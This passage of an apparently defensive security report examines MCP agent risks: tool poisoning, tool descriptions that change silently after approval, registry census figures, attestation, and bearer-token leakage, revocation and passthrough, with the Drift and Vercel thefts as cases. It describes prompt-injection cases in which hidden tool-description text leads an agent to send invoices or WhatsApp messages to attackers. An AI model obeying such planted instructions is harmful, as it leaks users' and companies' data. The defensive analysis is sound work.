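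Microsoft's incident response group (2026) described in a June post how this could happen to a finance team. The team's agent connects to a list of approved vendors, an email account and an outside server that checks bank details. The service owner approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review. Later, a developer updates it. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the full description now contains hidden instructions. If the platform doesn't require new approval for changed descriptions, the new description takes effect immediately.

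An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects recent unpaid invoices and sends a summary to the outside server as part of the bank-details check. The server returns a plausible answer, so the analyst sees nothing wrong. Every step was within the agent's permissions because the company had approved the tool, the analyst was allowed to see the invoices, and the data went to a permitted server.

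Microsoft says attackers used techniques like these against a growing range of company agents in 2026. It gives no count and declines to describe any affected organization, so its post is evidence that such attacks happen, but not of how often. Microsoft sells the controls it recommends, though its main advice requires no purchase. It advises companies to treat a changed tool description like a change to the agent's own instructions and have someone review it.

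A server can change a tool's description without a software update. The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes a demonstration with a tool server for the messaging service WhatsApp. Researchers connected a second, malicious server to the same agent. It presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The agent then disclosed the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted WhatsApp server.

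The NSA's broader finding also covers well-meant changes. A server that a company already trusts can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without anyone's approval, and users often don't find out. Some implementations can't record approvals at all. A service that was harmless when approved could therefore start using sensitive resources without triggering a review.

The NSA wrote this before the protocol's July 2026 revision, but the revision doesn't remove the problem. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. The protocol's change notices don't ensure consent, because a host can load the new tool list and continue without asking anyone.

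### Comparing tools with an approved copy

The most direct defense against a silent change is to record each tool's definition at approval and compare it with what the server offers later. Invariant Labs recommended this, known as pinning, in its first account of tool poisoning. The host doesn't need to compare the texts word by word. It can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the definition changes. A simplified version looks like this:

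```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

for tool in server.list_tools():
    if approved.get(tool["name"]) != fingerprint(tool):
        hold_for_review(tool)
```

The fingerprint should cover the whole definition, including the parameter list, because the model also reads the parameter list. In Microsoft's scenario, the check would have blocked the updated tool before the analyst asked the question, even though the tool's name and summary were unchanged.

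Pinning doesn't show whether the approved copy was safe. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026), a small company's account of its own system, acknowledges that a server poisoned before the first scan would be recorded as good. Workloft's comparison runs once a day, so a change can go unreported for almost 24 hours. The check is more useful when the host or a gateway runs it just before a new tool list reaches the model.

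A larger gap is that a server can change what a tool does without changing its description. If the translation server's operator started storing every customer reply the server translated, the tool's name, description and parameters could all stay the same. A company that runs its own servers can close much of this gap by reviewing the code and deploying only the version it reviewed, but it can't do that for a remote server that someone else runs.

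Detecting a change helps only if someone then decides how to respond. Trail of Bits recommends alerting users or administrators whenever a tool appears or its description changes. For the example company, an administrator is the better choice, because a support worker in the middle of a ticket has a strong incentive to click "approve" without studying the revised description. The alert should show exactly what changed. But even a spelling correction produces a new fingerprint, and an administrator who sees many harmless edits may stop reading them.

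Another approach is not to trust the server's text at all. *Weighing the Envelope* describes a proposed defense called TRUSTDESC, which generates each description from the tool's code. That could work for the example company's three internal servers, but it is much harder for the translation server, whose code runs on someone else's machines.

### How often registered servers change

The number of alerts a company should expect depends on how often servers change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all of MCP's official public registry, a catalog that hosts can use to look up servers. The August 2026 snapshot contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan could compare successive records for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version.

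Between versions, 51.1% of the 8,900 servers changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Rewritten descriptions count as silent changes, and 36.4% of the servers had one, so much of the silent change may be ordinary editing. These descriptions are the registry's summaries of whole servers, not the tool descriptions that the model reads.

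The registry doesn't version tool definitions. Its format has no place for them, so none of the 72,606 records contains one. The operator of the translation server could rewrite its tool description without changing the registry entry. The census therefore can't show how often tools change, and a company can't use the registry to check whether a tool still matches the version it approved.

The most concerning change for security is when a server keeps its name but moves its network address to a different host. Kraishan found this in 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company. But the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify software that already uses the server. A few servers had enormous numbers of versions, but counting at most 20 version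 changes per server moved the estimate by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed, but the figure is weak evidence for this. The time is presumably measured from when a server first appears in the registry, not from when a company installs it, and many authors probably correct a new entry within hours. A company that installs the server a month later reviews the corrected version. The median gap of one day between changed versions is more relevant, and suggests that changes come in quick bursts.

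Servers with silent changes were also more likely to have serious security problems. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and scanned code, the odds of at least one high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with a silent change as for the others (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). For example, if 10% of the other servers had such a finding, this odds ratio would mean that about 25% of the servers with a silent change had one.

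Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the problems to careless maintenance, so the changes may not cause the problems. Size and age may also contribute, since servers with more code or older repositories had more findings in a separate analysis, and the 2.96 figure isn't adjusted for either. A history of silent changes is still an easy warning sign to check, because anyone can see it in the registry without reading code. It seems more useful than popularity, which had almost no correlation with the number of findings.

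### Signed and attested servers

Kraishan recommends that the registry treat a move to another host as requiring new consent, and that software remember the host it first connected to. Attestation is a stronger version of this, in which a server presents a signed statement of its identity and the host application checks the signature before using the server.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a system, built by the company Enclawed. The server publishes a small signed document that gives its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. The host keeps a list of trusted signing keys and locks it at startup. If the signature is missing, invalid or from an unknown key, the strict version of the product refuses the connection, while the open version only warns. The document can also name the hosts for which it is valid, so a server that moved to an unlisted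 host would fail the check even if it kept its name. Separately, the host permits only named tools from each server.

Metere had a language model generate attempts to get past these checks. The system refused all 27,025 distinct misspelled or disguised tool names and all 14,378 forged documents. Refusal was close to certain by design, because the host accepts only exact names and the language model had no signing key. The more informative result was a weakness that testing exposed in an earlier version, which hadn't tied a document to particular hosts.

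Attestation doesn't detect tools that change silently after approval. As Metere says, the check establishes who runs the server when the host admits it, not what its tools do afterward. The signed document contains no tool definitions, and a list of permitted tool names still matches after a tool's description changes. Metere therefore proposes a separate monitor that compares tool definitions over time and uses the server's verified identity to confirm that they come from the right server.

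Huang and colleagues recommend signing the tool definitions themselves. Signatures would stop an outsider from altering a description on its way to the host. Because they verify a description's origin and not its safety, they wouldn't stop a malicious developer who holds the signing key, or an attacker who slips a change into an update before the legitimate operator signs it.

Metere notes that public tool servers don't yet publish attestation documents because no common standard exists, so Enclawed connects to Google's Gmail server through its own signed record of that server. This lets a company using Enclawed control which tools its agent uses, but the record includes no attestation from Google.

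### How common poisoned descriptions are

As part of the census, Kraishan also downloaded public code for 14,353 of the registered servers and used patterns of suspicious text and code to search it for eight kinds of security problem, including tool poisoning. The search found no signs of tool poisoning.

This finding is compatible with the laboratory results because the studies measure different things. Benchmarks such as MCPTox measure how often a model follows a poisoned description, while the census measures how many servers contain a recognizable one. An attack that works very reliably can still be rare in the census if few people have tried it or if they try it elsewhere.

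With a count of zero, Kraishan's statistical method still gives an upper bound of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) on the true rate, where *n* is the number of servers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14,353 servers, the bound is 0.027%, or about four servers. This assumes that the scanner would have recognized every poisoned description. If it recognized only one in four, the bound would be four times as high, at about 0.11%.

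The scanner recovered 69,027 tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so it had no tool descriptions to search in the rest. With 4,238 as *n*, the same formula gives about 0.09%, before any allowance for missed cases.

Kraishan tested the scanner's accuracy by checking 42 findings by hand for each of the seven kinds of problem it had found. Precision is the share of findings that turned out to be real:

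| Problem | Real cases out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Outside software without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
| Token passthrough | 33 | 79% |
| Network access without authentication | 30 | 71% |
| Fetching unchecked web addresses | 30 | 71% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 38% |
| Overly broad access | 10 | 24% |
| Running commands from unchecked input | 7 | 17% |

The scanner's overall precision was 56%. It did well when the problem was visible in the code and badly when the danger depended on how the program later used a value. Correcting for false alarms reduces the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%, most of it from unauthenticated network access. One person did all the checking, so it is unknown whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

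Tool poisoning isn't in the table because the scanner reported no cases of it to check. Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained real problems, neither of them tool poisoning. This suggests that the scanner misses few problems of the more common kinds, but because the sample contained no poisoned descriptions, it provides almost no information about how many of those the scanner would miss.

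The census would probably miss some poisoned descriptions. Its four patterns for tool poisoning look for signs such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or hide something from the user, and a false rule in ordinary business language may contain none of these. In MCPTox, adding conspicuous override phrases raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, so poisoned descriptions barely depend on the wording that a pattern scanner finds most easily. The census also searched public code rather than what running servers send. It left out the third of registered servers that had no code available, and attackers have an obvious reason not to publish their code.

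A scanner with looser criteria raises more false alarms. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, or about 104. A census more than seven times as large found none. The two studies covered different servers, but their results more likely differ because they drew the line between forceful and malicious descriptions in different places. Workloft points out that legitimate tools also tell the model to use them proactively. Kraishan's scanner deliberately ignores some such wording, which reduces false alarms but may let some attacks through.

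Companies can scan tool descriptions before the model reads them, and scanners appeared soon after the first warnings. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced one ten days after the company's account of tool poisoning. Workloft reports that its own scanner caught all 20 poisoned tools it planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. Those samples are small, and by the formula above, zero false alarms in 42 tools is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. Attackers may also write descriptions quite unlike the 20 that Workloft chose, and Workloft itself says that a plainly worded attack could go undetected.

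For a randomly chosen public server, the risk of overt tool poisoning looks low. If both headline figures are right, at most 27 of 100,000 such servers would be poisoned, and a model with the average attack success rate in MCPTox would follow the malicious text from about 10 of them. But companies don't choose servers at random, and attackers don't choose victims at random. The typical registered server has one star on GitHub, so the census is a poor guide to the few servers that many companies use. It also excludes private servers like the example company's three, where the risk depends on who can change the tool descriptions and whether anyone would notice.

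## How bearer tokens are issued, stored, leaked and revoked

Someone who steals an agent's bearer token can use it without going through the model, whereas tool poisoning works only if the model follows the hostile text. The damage from a stolen token depends on what it permits and how long it stays valid.

### Issue

The example company can give its agent access to customer records in two ways. An administrator can create a static token, a key that changes only when someone replaces it, and paste it into the agent's settings. Or the client can go through the OAuth sign-in and receive an access token that expires, typically within minutes or hours. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without making the worker sign in again. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, clients can't assume they will get a refresh token.

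A static token can leak on its first day, because a person sees and copies it and may send it to a colleague in a chat message. The OAuth sign-in avoids this because the browser carries only a one-time code. The client must present a secret it generated at the start of the sign-in to exchange that code for a token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

When an agent runs overnight, no worker is there to sign in, so its client usually gets access tokens by presenting its own secret, which is often static. The tokens may last only ten minutes, but a thief who takes the secret can request new ones until someone replaces the secret.

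### Storage

The simplest place to keep a token is a configuration file, which any program running under the user's account can usually read. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes several ways such a token can leak. Malware can scan the predictable folders where hosts keep their settings and logs. A flaw in unrelated software may let an attacker read files on the same machine. Other users of a shared computer may have permission to open the file, and backup software may copy it to cloud storage.

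Some hosts let the configuration file refer to an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tickets": {
      "url": "https://tickets.internal.example/mcp",
      "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer ${TICKETS_TOKEN}" }
    }
  }
}
```

Anyone who publishes this file reveals only the variable's name. But programs that the host starts often inherit its environment variables, so a malicious local tool server could read the token meant for the ticketing server. Crash reports may include the variables too. The host also has to get the variable from somewhere, often another file that contains the token.

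A secrets vault is a service that encrypts tokens, releases them to programs that prove their identity, and records each request. It reduces the number of copies of a token and makes the token much easier to replace. The program still has to hold the token in memory while using it, and malware with enough access can read it there, but that copy normally disappears when the program stops.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzed data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 had collected from 6,943 computers. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so moving one copy into a vault would typically leave seven stray copies behind. Most of the computers (59%) were automated build machines rather than personal workstations.

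The report says about 30% of the machines held more than 10 secrets, but GitGuardian's web page says 44%, which the counts in the page's chart support. The 30% figure is close to the share of machines with more than 20 secrets.

### Secrets in published configuration files

GitGuardian also scanned public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025. Its software recognizes known key formats by their patterns and uses machine learning to classify less regular secrets, such as passwords. Where it could, GitGuardian then checked whether each secret still worked, and it confirmed that 2,117 of the 24,008 (8.8%) did. The true number was probably higher, since many kinds of secrets can't be checked automatically.

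Secrets in MCP files made up less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub that year. But public files are a poor guide to companies' internal systems, where people tend to be less careful. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

Many of the exposed keys belong to web search services and would give a thief little beyond free searches. Database logins are more serious. In GitGuardian's chart of working secrets from MCP files, 14% are connection strings for PostgreSQL, a common database system. That would be about 300 logins, though some may only open a test database.

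GitGuardian partly blames the documentation for tool servers, which often tells users to put credentials directly in the configuration file. Popular setup guides show a key on the command line or a full database login in the settings. A developer who follows such a guide and then commits the file has published the credentials. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to this risk, a developer hard-codes a database password for a quick test. Automated scanners find it on GitHub within hours, and attackers have the customer database by morning.

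### Logs and text the model can read

The Model Context Protocol forbids clients from putting a token in the URL, which servers and browsers routinely record. The header that carries the token can also end up in logs, especially when someone turns on detailed logging to investigate a fault. If the support desk's agents make 800 calls a day, a gateway with that setting logs 800 copies of working tokens daily.

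The NSA advises companies to log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. These logs help in investigating an attack, but the logging software should remove credentials before writing each entry, because anyone who can read a credential in the logs can use it to act as the agent.

The model never needs the token, because the client adds it after the model has chosen a tool. The token can still get into the model's context by accident. A worker may paste it into the chat, a badly designed tool may take it as an argument, or an error message may repeat the whole failed request. An agent that can read files may open its own configuration. Once the token is in the context, a prompt injection can lead the model to send it to someone else, and the host may save it with the conversation.

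Support agents can encounter leaked credentials because people paste them into tickets. Among the internal leaks GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% occurred only outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. The example agent could retrieve a working password through an ordinary ticket search, even if nobody had attacked the company's token storage.

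OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, puts token mismanagement and secret exposure first in its MCP Top 10, ahead of permissions that grow over time and tool poisoning. The entry covers hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets in model memory or protocol logs. Attackers may retrieve them through prompt injection, compromised context or debugging records, and the result can be "full compromise of connected systems." OWASP doesn't explain its order, though the many routes and severe consequences may be why this risk comes first. The list is still in beta and includes no incident counts, so the ranking isn't evidence that token leaks are the most common MCP problem.

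### How long a stolen token works

If a thief steals a token at a random moment during its lifetime *L*, the token stays valid for another *L*/2 on average, unless someone revokes it first.

| What the thief takes | Average time it keeps working without revocation |
|---|---|
| 10-minute access token | 5 minutes |
| 30-day token | 15 days |
| 90-day refresh token for 10-minute access tokens | About 45 days |
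| Static token with no expiry date | No limit |

A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left, which is 5 minutes for a 10-minute token and 15 days for a 30-day token. This 4,320-fold difference is the main argument for short-lived tokens. They help even more when someone finds a leaked token late. A 10-minute token in last week's log has expired, while a 30-day token in the same log probably still works. Short-lived tokens help less against an attacker who controls the client's machine, because that attacker can copy each new token as it arrives.

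A stolen refresh token removes most of the benefit of short-lived access tokens, because the thief can exchange it for new ones as long as the refresh token remains valid. If the authorization server restarts the refresh token's 90-day lifetime at each renewal, the thief's access has no fixed end. Some clients must also present their own secret to renew, which stops a thief who has only the refresh token, but software on a worker's laptop usually can't store such a secret securely.

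Authorization servers can limit this through rotation, which replaces the refresh token at every use. If the thief renews first, the real client later presents a token that the server has already replaced. The server can't identify the thief, but it can cancel the whole series of tokens and make the worker sign in again. Rotation doesn't help if the real client never tries to renew again, for example because the worker has left the company.

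Revocation matters most for long-lived tokens. If the company revokes a stolen 30-day token one day after the theft, the average exposure falls from 15 days to just under one. A 10-minute token would have expired long before then. Revocation may not take effect immediately, because many tool servers check an access token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the authorization server, and accept a revoked token until it expires. If access tokens last 10 minutes, revoking the refresh token still ends the thief's access within 10 minutes.

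A leaked static token keeps working until someone notices the leak and replaces the token, and often nobody does. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed were working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Neglect is partly to blame, but a company may also have copied the same key into build systems, several repositories and a supplier's software, and replacing it could break any of them. If the company doesn't know where the key is used, leaving it active carries the least risk of an immediate outage.

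Static tokens are convenient, especially for unattended jobs and older services that don't support OAuth. A company that keeps one should at least set an expiry date, record every place that uses it and practice replacing it. Where systems support it, GitGuardian recommends using a framework such as SPIFFE to give each program a verifiable identity that it can use to obtain short-lived credentials.

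### What the protocol requires

In May 2026 the NSA found that MCP relies on bearer tokens without specifying how to manage their refresh, revocation and reuse. According to the NSA, some drafts recommend expiry and rotation, but the core specification requires neither. The agency warns that attackers could replay messages or reuse valid sessions to act as a legitimate client undetected.

The NSA assessed the November 2025 specification. The July 2026 revision removed sessions but still relies on bearer tokens. The revision requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and in transit.

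The NSA's finding is somewhat too broad, because MCP also requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1. The draft of that standard requires them to protect the refresh tokens of clients that can't store a secret securely, either by rotating the tokens or by tying them to a key. The finding still matters in practice because companies choose their own token lifetimes, and these protections don't cover servers that use static API keys. One company using MCP could issue 10-minute tokens while another keeps a three-year-old key in a settings file.

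### The Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases. This connection carried the same risk as an MCP deployment, though it wasn't one, because an outside AI service held tokens for its customers' internal records.

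Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code and added a guest user. Mandiant's final summary adds that the attacker used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and took some from environment variables. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker reached that environment or why the tokens were there.

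*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that the exports from Salesforce began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the stolen data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. On 9 August, the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

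One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

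An export that fast would often finish before a short-lived token expired. A 10-minute token stolen at a random moment would have enough time left in about two-thirds of cases. A short lifetime would have hindered the earlier days of exploration more. But The Hacker News reports that the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens would probably have made little difference here.

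Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known theft. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft. Cloudflare didn't learn until 23 August that the breach affected it. The delay mattered because revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable the other credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched its own stolen cases, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It found no suspicious use of those tokens.

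The clean-up also showed that OAuth tokens can be easier to revoke than static keys. Salesloft could invalidate every affected OAuth token by replacing the keys it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke each key themselves, in each service.

Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its third-party connections every week. By the earlier formula, a secret stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, which is an improvement but still long enough for a three-minute export. Cloudflare's advice to restrict connections to known network addresses would have been more useful in this case, because Drift's legitimate traffic came from a published set of addresses and the attacker logged in from others.

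### A similar theft in 2026

An April 2026 incident at the cloud hosting company Vercel followed a similar path, starting at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite helps people create documents and presentations with AI agents. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the incident didn't affect the company's enterprise customers, whose systems run in their own environments.

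At least one Vercel employee had connected the consumer product to a work account and, according to Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted environment variables that Vercel classed as non-sensitive. Trend Micro says the attack reportedly affected a limited subset of customer projects.

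Vercel's systems were three steps away from the original infection, and Vercel had no control over how Context.ai stored tokens. Even perfect storage of Vercel's own tokens would not have stopped the attack. A company in this position can only limit which outside services its employees connect and what those services may do.

### Tokens tied to a key

Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it. Two standards address this by tying the token to a private key that the client never sends.

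In the first, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), the client generates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it requests a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of that public key in the token. For each call, the client then signs a short proof with its private key. The proof contains something like this:

```json
{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://customers.internal.example/mcp",
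  "iat": 1796428800,
  "jti": "a-new-random-value",
  "ath": "hash-of-the-access-token"
}
```

The signed proof contains the request method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token, and rejects proofs that are too old. With mutual TLS, the client instead proves that it holds the private key for a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the server compares that certificate with the fingerprint in the token.

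With either method, a thief who finds the token in a log, a ticket or a published file can't use it without the private key. This removes most of the danger from the accidental leaks described above. But if the key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both. Hardware that signs requests without releasing the key prevents the key from being copied, though malware on the machine may still be able to request signatures. Neither method helps against prompt injection, because the rightful client signs the harmful call.

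Tokens tied to keys might not have stopped the Drift thefts, because an attacker who could read the tokens in Drift's cloud environment might have read the keys there too. If Drift had kept the keys in separate hardware, the attacker would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing and cutting off the access.

DPoP also protects MCP less well because its proof covers the address of a request but not its content, and calls to every tool on a server go to the same address. A proof made for a customer lookup would therefore also work for a deletion, so the server should refuse any proof it has already seen. The NSA recommends signing the MCP message itself, with an expiry time and protection against replay, which would cover the content.

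MCP's authorization rules list bearer tokens among their standards, but not DPoP or mutual TLS. The example company could still add either one, since it controls the agent and its three internal servers. Mutual TLS fits more easily into the existing rules because the token still travels in the usual bearer header, while DPoP uses a different label. Adding either to an outside vendor's server requires the vendor's support.

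### Keeping tokens away from the agent

MCP already separates the model from the token. To preserve that separation, tools shouldn't accept credentials as arguments or return them in results. The agent's file-reading and command-line tools should also run under an account that can't open the host's settings or read its environment variables.

A stronger design keeps the token off the agent's machine. The agent sends its call to a gateway, which decides whether to allow it, fetches the token from a vault and adds it to the request. The agent holds only a short-lived credential for the gateway. LatticeFlow, which turned OWASP's list into a set of controls, recommends storing secrets in vaults and supplying them only at runtime. NHIMG, a group that specializes in credentials for software, would go further and issue access only after a specific action is approved. Either design would make a stolen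 laptop or a leaked configuration file much less useful to an outsider, particularly if the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway.

But a gateway or hosting service that holds everyone's tokens is an attractive target, as Drift was. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in the build process of Smithery, a popular registry that also hosts tool servers. The flaw exposed a token with excessive permissions, which an attacker could have used to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the API keys of thousands of customers. The example company could reduce this risk by giving each tool server its own vault entry and letting the gateway fetch only the token that the current call needs.

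A gateway also can't stop a hostile ticket from triggering a customer export if its rules permit exports.

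## How authority is passed from the agent to the service behind the server

The agent's token authorizes a call only to the tool server. The example company's customer-records server doesn't hold the records, so to answer a lookup it has to send a second request to the company's customer database service. That request also needs a credential.

### Two requests, two credentials

A remote tool server accepts and checks tokens from agents. It also acts as a client of the service behind it, to which it must prove its own authorization. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested also used OAuth as clients of another service.

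A single customer lookup therefore depends on checks in three places:

| Hop | What the sender presents | What the receiver should check |
|---|---|---|
| Client to authorization server | The worker's sign-in and the client's identity | Who the worker is, which client is asking, and where the reply will go |
| Client to customer-records server | A token for that server | Signature, expiry, audience and scope |
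| Customer-records server to customer database | A separate credential for the database | That the credential is valid there, and that this worker may see this record |

The protocol covers the first two hops in detail, but as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* points out, it doesn't specify how the server authenticates to the service behind it. Each company therefore has to choose a method.

The simplest choice is one database login for the whole tool server. The database then can't distinguish between workers, so the server has to enforce each worker's limits itself. Alternatively, each worker can approve the server's access to the service, and the server stores a separate token for each of them. This suits outside services, but the stored tokens make the server an attractive target for attackers.

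In token exchange, the server sends the agent's token to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the database. Stack Overflow recommends this when the service behind the server accepts OAuth tokens. The agent's token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "worker-117",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://customers.internal.example/mcp",
  "scope": "customers:read"
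}
```

The new token has a different audience and lists the programs acting for the worker:

```json
{
  "sub": "worker-117",
  "aud": "https://database.internal.example",
  "scope": "records:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "customer-records-server",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

With this token, the database can apply the worker's own limits, such as access only to customers in one region, and log the worker, the agent and the tool server. Many databases accept only ordinary logins, so companies that use them have to put the worker's limits into the tool server's code.

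### Why a token names its audience

A client must name the tool server it wants to use both when it opens the sign-in page and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience, and the tool server must refuse any token with a different audience.

The audience check matters because a tool server receives the tokens of everyone who calls it. Without it, the example company's three servers would accept any valid token from the company's authorization server. Someone who took over the ticketing server could then collect the tokens that arrive with ticket searches and use them to read customer records. The tokens would have genuine signatures and wouldn't have expired, and a vague scope such as `read` might fit both servers.

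Clients must name the server even if the authorization server ignores the name, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the binding works only where the authorization server supports it. The tool server must still find a way to verify that a token was meant for it. Before connecting any tool servers, a company should therefore find out whether its existing sign-in system puts an audience in its tokens.

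### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, the tool server forwards the agent's token to the service behind it instead of using a second credential. This is attractive because it takes about one line of code and still lets the service identify which worker is making the request, which a shared login wouldn't.

Under the authorization rules in the Model Context Protocol specification, servers must not "accept or transit any other tokens" than those valid for their own resources. The security requirements also forbid a server to forward a token it has properly checked to the service behind it.

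The ban on forwarding tokens follows from audience binding. A forwarded token works only if a check is missing or too loose. Either the tool server accepts a token meant for the database, the database accepts a token meant for the tool server, or the authorization server issues tokens that work at both.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several consequences, including that callers can get around controls. If the customer-records server limits each worker to 100 lookups an hour, but the worker's token also works at the database, anyone holding the token can query the database directly, without the limit.

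Logs can also identify the wrong caller. The database may record a request as coming from the worker's agent when the tool server sent it. The tool server may also be unable to read a token that another service issued, so it can't tell its own clients apart. Someone investigating a suspicious export would have trouble establishing which program made it.

Token theft is also more damaging if all three tool servers and the three services behind them accept the same token, because the thief can use it in six places instead of one.

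In Kraishan's census of registered servers, the scanner flagged token passthrough in 98 of 14,353 servers, or 0.68%. Correcting for false alarms reduces this to about 77 servers, or 0.54%. The rate must be higher among servers that could make this mistake, because the total includes many that run locally or never receive a token from a caller.

The corrected figure also leaves out cases the scanner missed. Kraishan's sample of 120 unflagged files contained two real problems, both token passthrough. If those files were typical of the nearly 250,000 in the census, the scanner would have missed passthrough in about 4,000 files. Two cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that 0.54% could be much too low.

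### Keeping users and customers apart

A tool server can return the wrong person's data even when every token is correct. The best-known example is a bug at the project-management company Asana. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana released its tool server on 1 May 2025 and found on 4 June that the bug could expose one organization's data to users from another. The exposure covered "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects," within the limits of the user's permissions. Asana found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug.

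The bug seems to have existed since the first release, which would mean about five weeks of exposure. Asana took the server offline and told customers on 16 June, 12 days after the bug was discovered. SANS NewsBites reports that the company also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. Asana offered customers logs for their own users and asked them to delete any data they had received from other organizations.

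Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in a database query, a shared cache or something else. The error's effect still indicates that the software failed to confirm that the data belonged to the caller's organization before returning it, because the check was either missing or ineffective.

None of the token checks described above would have caught this. The callers were genuine customers, and their tokens could have had the right audience and scope. The check has to compare the record with the person asking for it. In the example company's customer lookup, it might look like this:

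```python
def get_customer(token, customer_id):
    record = database.find(customer_id)
    allowed = regions_for(token.subject)
    if record is None or record.region not in allowed:
        raise NotFound()
    return record
```

The function takes the worker's identity from the verified token, not from an argument that the model fills in. If the model supplied the identity, a hostile ticket could lead it to name a different worker. The function also gives the same answer for a forbidden record as for one that doesn't exist, so a caller can't use it to find out which customer numbers are real.

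The customer-records server has 12 tools, and a developer could easily forget this check in one of them. Having the database apply the rule to every query is safer, if the database can identify the worker. Either way, the company can catch the most obvious failures by creating two test workers with access to different regions and confirming that neither can retrieve the other's customers through any of the 12 tools.

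### When many clients share one approval

A server with one broad database login can become a confused deputy if it doesn't check whom it is acting for. OAuth can create a similar problem when a tool server connects agents to an outside service.

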